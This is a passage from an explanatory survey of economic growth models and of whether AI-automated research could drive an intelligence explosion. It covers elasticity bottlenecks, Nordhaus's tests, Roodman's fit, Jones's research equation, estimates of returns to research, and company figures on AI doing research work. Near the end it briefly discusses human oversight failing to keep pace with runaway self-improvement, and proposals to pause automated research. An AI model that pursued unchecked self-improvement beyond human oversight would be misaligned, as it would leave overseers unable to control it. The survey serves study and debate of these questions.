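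(1/u)^(1/(1 − ε))

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest increase in output when 90% of tasks are free |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 10-fold |
| 0.2 | 18-fold |
| 0.5 | 100-fold |
| 0.9 | 10 billion-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A superintelligence that did the free tasks a million times better would not raise these figures. If the elasticity is below 1, output cannot become infinite while people still do any essential task, unless they get endlessly better at it. But the limit on output may be high. A hundredfold increase over twenty years is growth of 26 per cent a year, so an economy with bottlenecks could still come close to Davidson's 30 per cent for two decades before levelling off.

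The same arithmetic explains how two centuries of automation could pass without growth accelerating. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth of 2 per cent a year requires machines to take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Workers keep a large share of income because their remaining tasks are the expensive ones. Growth of 30 per cent a year would require machines to take over about 12 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

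Aghion and colleagues thought that natural laws might be the final bottleneck on growth. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. Power stations have improved only modestly over the same period and face a thermodynamic limit on their efficiency. The paper also describes an economy in which AI stops growth because each invention immediately makes the last one obsolete, so nobody can profit from funding the human part of research and innovation stops. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, found the same wide range in the broader literature, with standard models giving anything from negative growth to infinite output.

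### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for climate economics, searched American statistics for early signs of explosive growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015, published in a journal in 2021) defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20 per cent a year. In his model, if the elasticity of substitution between information and the rest of the economy is above 1, which is also the critical value in Quiggin's argument about demand for computing, information technology gradually comes to dominate the economy and growth accelerates.

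He ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information technology that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth exploded after about 70 years. The simulation suggested what economists should see beforehand, and the 2015 version of the paper compared those signs with the record:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | American record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to the goods whose prices fall fastest | It shifted slightly the other way between 1929 and 2012 | Negative |
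| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down | Negative |
| Capital's share of income heads for 100% | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, compared with wages | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output from 1960 to 2012 | Negative |
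| Information takes over the capital stock | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages grow ever faster | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

In the simulation, capital takes nearly all income, but the economy grows so fast that the small remainder makes workers rich. The test on wages may therefore surprise the many people who expect machines to drive wages down.

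Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line to estimate when the singularity would arrive. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The spread of information capital put the singularity more than a century away. If his model is right, these dates are probably too late, because it predicts that the trends will steepen.

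Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, had argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy 77 per cent of information technology, so most of the benefit should appear in the productivity of other industries. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5 per cent of the economy. He calculated that if statisticians understated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, they would understate growth in the whole economy by only 0.025 points. The 2015 figure is ten times too low, because a tenth of 2.5 per cent is 0.25 per cent. An error of 0.25 points would matter in studies of the productivity slowdown, but it is too small to conceal the rapid acceleration in growth that a singularity would bring.

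The tests are good evidence that no singularity had begun by about 2014, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once machines could do most jobs. The elasticity Nordhaus was trying to detect describes how well spreadsheets and search engines replace other inputs, and that elasticity would change if a computer could replace its user.

### Twelve thousand years of output

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the model, growth tends to rise with the size of the economy, but random shocks can speed it up or, like the Black Death, set it back. He ran the model thousands of times to see the range of histories it could produce. Most of the historical estimates fell close to the middle of that range.

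Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. It gives a chance of only 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. Roodman's calculation leaves out any uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure, so this figure describes the model more than the world.

When Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data and used it to predict the next observation, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90 per cent of its predictions, so the model underestimates the industrial revolution. Output since 1990 has been lower than it predicts. Roodman (2020) also found, in the technical companion *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, that the infinity disappears if the economy can use up natural resources, in which case an explosion can lead to a collapse. He took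 the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a forecast for 2047.

The recent overestimate is large. On Roodman's simple curve, output reaches 500 trillion dollars ten years before the singularity and 30.7 quadrillion one year before it. This implies a growth rate of about 1.8 divided by the number of years left, or roughly 6 per cent in 2019 and more than 8 per cent in 2026. The actual rate has been about 3 per cent. Growth has fallen below the curve much as population fell below the 1960 curve, although population growth was declining, whereas output growth has only failed to rise.

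Other fits to similar data give different dates. Hanson's hyperbola became infinite in 2004, while *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* put the date at 2052, give or take ten years. Roodman (2026) keeps the median of 2047 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a new version of his paper, and contrasts it with the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less as population levels off and poor countries catch up. He argues that accelerating growth is easier to explain in theory than constant growth, which is true of Kremer's model. But growth accelerates in that model because higher output leads to a larger population, which no longer happens.

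### Even odds and a low threshold

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) weighs a dozen arguments about what would happen if AI could do most valuable work. By explosive growth they mean a rate about ten times what is normal in today's richest countries. Three of the arguments support it:

- An economy that can build workers as well as machines can double both, which by itself doubles output, and any new ideas add to that.
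- A digital workforce can grow far faster than a human one.
- Automating a large share of tasks within a few years would squeeze an enormous one-off gain into a short time.

Critics object that governments might restrict AI, developers might fail to make it do what people want, automation might be slow, and essential inputs such as land and energy might run short. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that few of these objections were likely to be decisive, and complained that many critics give no numbers. The energy limit, for example, can be estimated. Sunlight delivers roughly 5,000 times as much power to the Earth's surface as people now use. Capturing 1 per cent of it would allow the economy to grow by 30 per cent a year for 15 years, even with no improvement in efficiency. The energy limit would eventually stop an explosion, but only after the economy had grown fiftyfold.

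They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and warned against placing much confidence in that figure. One reason is that the forecast applies growth models to a largely automated economy, but economists have tested those models only in economies where people do most of the work.

Davidson and colleagues' 2026 model added the feedback loops inside the AI industry. In the model, AI helps to produce goods and to design better chips and algorithms, which make more AI available. Growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually produces more than a dollar of output. Automating 13 per cent of tasks in every industry is enough to cause this, and automating 8 per cent doubles the long-run growth rate. The threshold is so low mainly because research on chips has produced unusually large improvements. Automating a task in that research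 moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

Just above the threshold, output could still take many decades to become infinite. In a rough calculation with fully automated software research and a little automation elsewhere, the singularity arrives within six years.

Both results leave out bottlenecks, because the model sets the elasticity of substitution at 1. This assumption matters more than any other. With an elasticity of 0.5, making 13 per cent of tasks free would raise output only once, by at most 32 per cent. Davidson and colleagues say they consider bottlenecks important. They cite a 2026 working paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which each addition to the stock of AI workers is worth less than the last because people cannot keep up with their part of the work. Davidson and colleagues answer that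 machines might take over new tasks quickly enough to make up for this. That is possible in principle, but whether 13 per cent is enough would then depend on the pace of automation, which the threshold does not measure.

### World output in 2026

World output shows no sign of explosive growth. NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* puts growth at 2.7 per cent in 2025 and projects about the same rate through 2027, far below Nordhaus's 20 per cent and Davidson's 30 per cent. Productivity in a single firm or industry could be rising much faster without showing up in this figure, but a worldwide surge would show up unless people had cut their working hours to match.

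Davidson and colleagues note that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year. But computing power is the input whose past growth did the least to speed up the economy.

Output is likely to be a late indicator in any case. With an elasticity of 0.5, making the first tenth of all tasks free raises output by at most 23 per cent, or about one percentage point of growth a year if it takes two decades. Making half of them free raises output fourfold, and making nine-tenths free raises it a hundredfold. Economists could see the change earlier in the three quantities that determine the outcome in Davidson and colleagues' model: labour's share of income, the share of tasks that machines do, and the returns to research.

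## From 2023: whether AI research can drive its own acceleration

The returns to research determine whether machines that did all AI research would keep speeding it up or would gradually slow down as new ideas became harder to find. Tom Davidson's 2023 forecasting model was one of the first formal accounts of a take-off to include this feedback. In his model, as computing power grows and software improves, machines take over more tasks, which speeds up the design of the next chips and software. He defined take-off as the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and his median estimate of its length was about three years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the economics of the subject to his model and to a 2017 paper by Aghion and colleagues on machines that do research.

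Davidson's model needed many settings that nobody had measured. Much of the later work uses a far smaller model with one main equation.

### The research feedback equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how technology grows:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

For AI, A is the quality of the software, L is the amount of research labour and δ sets the pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, and in Jones's model it is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, the software improves by a smaller percentage each year.

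With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, L depends on computing power, C, and on how much work the software gets out of it. Software that needs half as much computation lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers, so

L = CA

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* substitutes this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

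With a fixed stock of chips, C^λ is a constant, which leaves the basic growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if p is above 1, and that requires λ to be greater than β. Economists usually write the condition as

r = λ/β > 1

and call r the returns to research effort.

The letter r can cause confusion when comparing papers, because Ord uses it for the exponent p rather than the ratio. The ratio and the exponent pass 1 at the same point, but they are different numbers. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.2. Current estimates put β close to 1, which makes the two almost equal and the confusion easy to miss.

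The equation describes a growing number of researchers of equal ability. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a rough lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### How large r is

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, a modeller can estimate r without knowing λ or β. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of software, δ·L^λ·A^(−β). This stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so

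r = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

In other words, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5 for the density of transistors on a chip and about a third for the American economy as a whole.

AI software seems to lie between them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

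The uncertainty is much wider than the range of central values suggests. The 90 per cent intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield as its researchers. If ideas came from a neighbouring field whose workforce was growing at a different rate, the estimate of r would be wrong.

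Chan and colleagues also give a reason the estimates may be too high. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains to models trained with a lot of computation and fairly small gains to others. A researcher who credits such gains to software alone will overestimate what a larger workforce could achieve with the same chips. The estimates may also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training. They also assume that better researchers are worth no more than extra ones, although many mediocre scientists may be unable to replace one genius.

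Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A λ above 1 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas the usual assumption is that added researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Growing computing power may be inflating the figures.

### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues used these averages to calculate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. The growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A therefore makes progress 31 per cent faster, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. They took 4.5 months for the first doubling, from recent estimates of how quickly software reduces the computation needed for training. A tenfold pace requires about eight and a half doublings. They rounded this up to nine, which take

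4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that pace, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does now.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, worked out the same example as a continuous curve. If g is the starting growth rate, the curve becomes infinite after

t* = 1/((λ − β)·g)

A doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to a g of 0.154 per month, and t* is then 16.65 months. The formula gives these values along the way:

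| Months after full automation | Software quality | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 377 | 10 |
| 16 | 4,100 | 26 |
| 16.65 | infinite | infinite |

The tenfold pace comes after 15 months on Li's curve and 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation because the two treat the first doubling differently. On Li's curve, growth speeds up during the first doubling, so it takes only 3.9 months. If the first doubling took 4.5 months instead, the curve would reach the tenfold pace at about 17 months and infinity at 19.

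The choice of r matters far more. With β still at 1.01, an r of 1.2 gives a tenfold pace after 29 months, and an r of 1.9 gives it after six and a half. If the ratio stays at 1.39 but λ cannot exceed 1, the wait is 21 months. Li and colleagues also tried a spread of r values that matched the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which gave a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. In those cases the median wait for the infinity was about 17 months, but 15 per cent of the waits were longer than five years. The average wait was infinite, because an r only just above 1 can delay the infinity almost for ever. Li and colleagues describe all these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

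The calculation also leaves out the sudden increase in the workforce that full automation would bring. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, each day. In one test, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. Together, these figures imply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. The leading companies employ thousands. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 would mean that a thousandfold increase in researchers made progress about 16,000 times faster on the first day. Chan and colleagues avoid this implausible result by starting at the present pace. They also warn that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few per cent a year.

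### What could slow the machines down

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes. An r above 1 counters only the objection about diminishing returns.

Computing power is a constraint because researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a far larger workforce would have to share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computation in 2024 for the final training of models, and most of the rest for experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't remove the problem, because they reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. Nobody knows whether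 experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but a small experiment would have understated the Transformer's value.

Data may also run short, because the supply of text on the Internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn which attempts succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. It is less suited to biology, where checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

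The evidence on tasks that resist automation is mostly theoretical. Davidson and colleagues' 2026 model allows an explosion despite such tasks if machines take over new ones quickly enough, but no one has measured which research tasks will resist automation. Cunningham and colleagues show how these tasks could turn an explosion into a short spurt, which would look like the start of an explosion in early measurements. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each of which uses half the computation, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computation that process needs, the total falls by half and then stops falling.

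Training runs, which can take three months or more, are the clearest example of a slow process. Developers can improve a finished model repeatedly without training a new one, and more efficient training would reach a given level of capability sooner. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence about how far either method could go. The length of the cycle greatly affects the mathematics.

### Why a vertical curve needs ever shorter cycles

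Ord shows that growth can overtake every exponential without ever becoming infinite. Let f(A) be the speed at which A grows. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

If f(A) = A², the total is finite and the curve has a vertical asymptote. With f(A) = A·log A, growth still accelerates forever, but the total is infinite and the curve is a double exponential, the form Kurzweil preferred. Growth could follow this curve if each researcher's contribution rose in proportion to the logarithm of the community's size.

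In a continuous equation this middle ground is very narrow. Ord's more important point is that self-improvement happens in steps. An AI system has to find an improvement, and someone or something has to build it into the next system before that system can start working. The time this loop takes is called the generation time. If it has a minimum above zero, only finitely many loops can happen before a given date. Each loop adds a finite amount of capability, so capability stays finite up to that date, however large the steps become.

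A vertical curve therefore requires two things. The generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up without limit. Success on one cannot make up for failure on the other, as two of Ord's examples show when the first turn takes a year:

- In one process, turn number n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2^A. The times 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up without limit, so capability never becomes infinite.
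- In another, turn number n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. These times have a finite sum, so capability does become infinite.

If the first process starts at a capability of 1, it passes 10^600 after 25 months, while the second takes about a hundred years to reach infinity. Whether a growth curve has an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the growth would be.

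Generation times differ greatly between kinds of improvement. A new way of making chips can take decades, a better training method takes months, and an agent can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the system, and Ord expects their gains to run out unless the rest improves too. He thinks growth will most plausibly be faster than exponential while machines replace slow human work, then exponential but very fast once the generation time stops falling, and will finally level off. He adds that a steady tenfold speed-up would still bring a decade of progress every year.

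This is a good correction to the simple equation, which gives a finite date for every r above 1. It doesn't weaken the case for acceleration itself, and it doesn't establish how short the cycle could become.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a delay in the equation. They assumed that better software joins the research effort only after a fixed time D:

dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·[k·A(t − D)]^λ

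Here c and k are constants. During any period of length D, the research labour depends only on software that already existed when the period began, so capability never becomes infinite, whatever the value of r. Even so, with a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software a thousand times as good as today's would be a million times as good after one doubling and a trillion times as good after the next.

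The delay also slows progress well before the point where the model's growth becomes infinite. If software had been doubling every 4.5 months up to full automation, a rough numerical solution with a three-month delay gives about twice the starting pace after 15 months, compared with ten times without the delay. A three-month delay for every improvement is probably too pessimistic, since companies can use some improvements immediately. But a forecast that ignores deployment time could be wrong by a year or more even if its value of r is right.

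A company could slow the process by giving some of its AI researchers other work, such as safety. In the version of Li and colleagues' model without a delay, permanently moving half of them would postpone the infinity from 16.65 months to about 44. Avoiding it would require moving a growing share of them, from 47 per cent at ten times today's capability to 85 per cent at a thousand times. Li and colleagues caution that removing the infinity would not guarantee that human oversight kept up.

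### How early anyone could tell

Progress comes in separate improvements that arrive at irregular times, so an observer may take a while to distinguish acceleration from luck. Li and colleagues calculated how long. In their test, the observer knows the starting pace and exactly how much faster each improvement would make the next one arrive. The observer then has to decide between steady growth and acceleration with an error rate of at most 5 per cent. Times in the table are in months from the start:

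| Size of each improvement | Date of the infinity (middle 90%) | Improvements the observer must see | Average time of the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small improvements, its acceleration becomes visible while more than half the time remains. With a few breakthroughs instead, the date is far less predictable, and evidence of acceleration comes almost too late to use. The steady trends of the past decade suggest small improvements, though a few large ones, such as the Transformer, have mattered a great deal.

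A real observer would need longer than the table suggests. Outsiders see model releases and selected statistics rather than every improvement, and they don't know the starting pace or how much acceleration to look for. They could also have information the test leaves out, such as a company's own records of its research progress.

Ord also warns against reading too much into a short run of data. If a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, continuing that pattern for a year would increase it 310-fold. It would never become infinite, though many people would conclude from the first three months that it was heading there. The choice of measure can also mislead. The average time between a machine's failures goes to infinity when the machine stops failing, which means only that its reliability has reached 100 per cent. METR's time horizon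 behaves somewhat like this, so even an infinite horizon might just mean perfect performance on a limited range of computer tasks.

### What companies and outside testers have measured

Most published measurements cover the work AI does inside the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, that each engineer added roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The share of OpenAI's research computation that went to internal AI coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. By mid-August, according to Li and colleagues, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human employee.

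These figures show that automation is spreading very quickly, but they measure activity more than progress. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. Writing eight times as many lines of code does not necessarily produce eight times as many useful ideas. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that its computing power increased over the same period and that its agents still depend on human direction.

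Estimates of the effect on productivity are lower and vary widely. In a METR survey, technical workers thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a self-reported figure of about 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the size of these estimates is hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear.

Tests of research ability give mixed results. Models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to improve a program's performance on a clear measure, but they often fail at complicated debugging. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Charles Foster of METR called a benchmark of self-contained, easily checked tasks "an early warning sign" because there is a big gap between it and real AI research.

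One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept and note that workshops can have lower standards than the main programme. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues (2025) in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's ideas. But they also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found a range of weaknesses in how AI carries out research and in its research taste.

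### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the question of how much work AI does and ask whether each gain in its ability leads to a large enough further gain. They call the process a self-sustaining acceleration if AI progress would speed up even with no growth in human labour or training computation. This requires

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better software) > 1

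Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Chan and colleagues assume full automation in their calculation, so the two responses multiply to 1 and only r matters. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the current values of all three terms.

They set r to 1 because the efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and computing power. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where one more point requires software that is about 15 per cent more efficient. The loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has made research about 9 per cent more productive since coding agents appeared.

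By that estimate, one extra point leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.35 of another, and so on, until the gains fade out at a total of about two and a half points. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, this corresponds to each step triggering, on average, less than one further step. AI research continues to advance because companies keep adding chips and people, and AI increases the effect of both. Without those additions, the loop could not keep accelerating.

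The conclusion depends heavily on rough inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency improves threefold a year, but one estimate they list is tenfold. Using that estimate would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the present 9 per cent. However, research effort may now be growing much faster than they assumed, given the hundredfold rise in OpenAI's use of coding agents. In that case, r would be lower and the threshold higher.

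Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the effect of capability on research, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a factor for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, running AI would have to take about half of research spending to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 no share would be enough. Companies don't publish the share, so it is one of the figures the researchers ask them to release.

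The paper finds that the effect has been rising and doesn't treat 9 per cent as a constant. It also doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note published by METR (2026), two of its authors list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but say that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of them. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

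Evidence from later in the year doesn't settle the matter. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic, but a company could work 1.7 times as fast as before and stay at that pace indefinitely. Meeting the threshold for a self-sustaining loop would require the speed-up to keep growing by a sufficient amount with each improvement in the models, after allowing for additional chips and staff.

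An acceleration could also be real but narrow, an objection Tadepalli raised to the November forecasts. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, whether a runaway occurs depends only on the abilities that improve algorithms, not on the broader abilities that raise economic output. The research loop could therefore run away while most of the economy hardly changed.

### Claims that it has begun

Several prominent people in the industry have said that the process is already under way. Altman wrote in June 2025 that the take-off had started, and he called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. At the launch of GPT-5 that summer, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", in which one model helps generate the data that trains the next. Musk said in January 2026 that humanity had entered the singularity.

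Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean. According to METR's note, Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy count any feedback from AI's abilities to its improvement as recursive self-improvement. By that standard the claim is true but uninformative, because earlier technologies, including computers, had such feedback too. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for a system that improves itself with no human involvement. Neither stricter condition had been shown to hold when Altman and Musk spoke, and the best available estimate from September 2026 still puts the feedback below the strength it needs to sustain itself.

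Altman's word "larval" describes the evidence of 2025 fairly well. His claim that the take-off had started goes beyond that evidence, because a take-off starts from roughly human-level AI, and the systems of that summer could not yet do most of a researcher's job. Musk's statement is harder to defend, because machines had not passed people at most intellectual work by January 2026. His looser standard for self-improvement does not make up for this, since a feedback loop can exist for years without leading to superintelligence.

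Both men might instead mean that nobody can now stop the process. The measurements cover only the speed of research, so they can't show whether companies or governments could halt it. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, still propose limits on how quickly capabilities may increase and ways to pause automated research in particular data centres.
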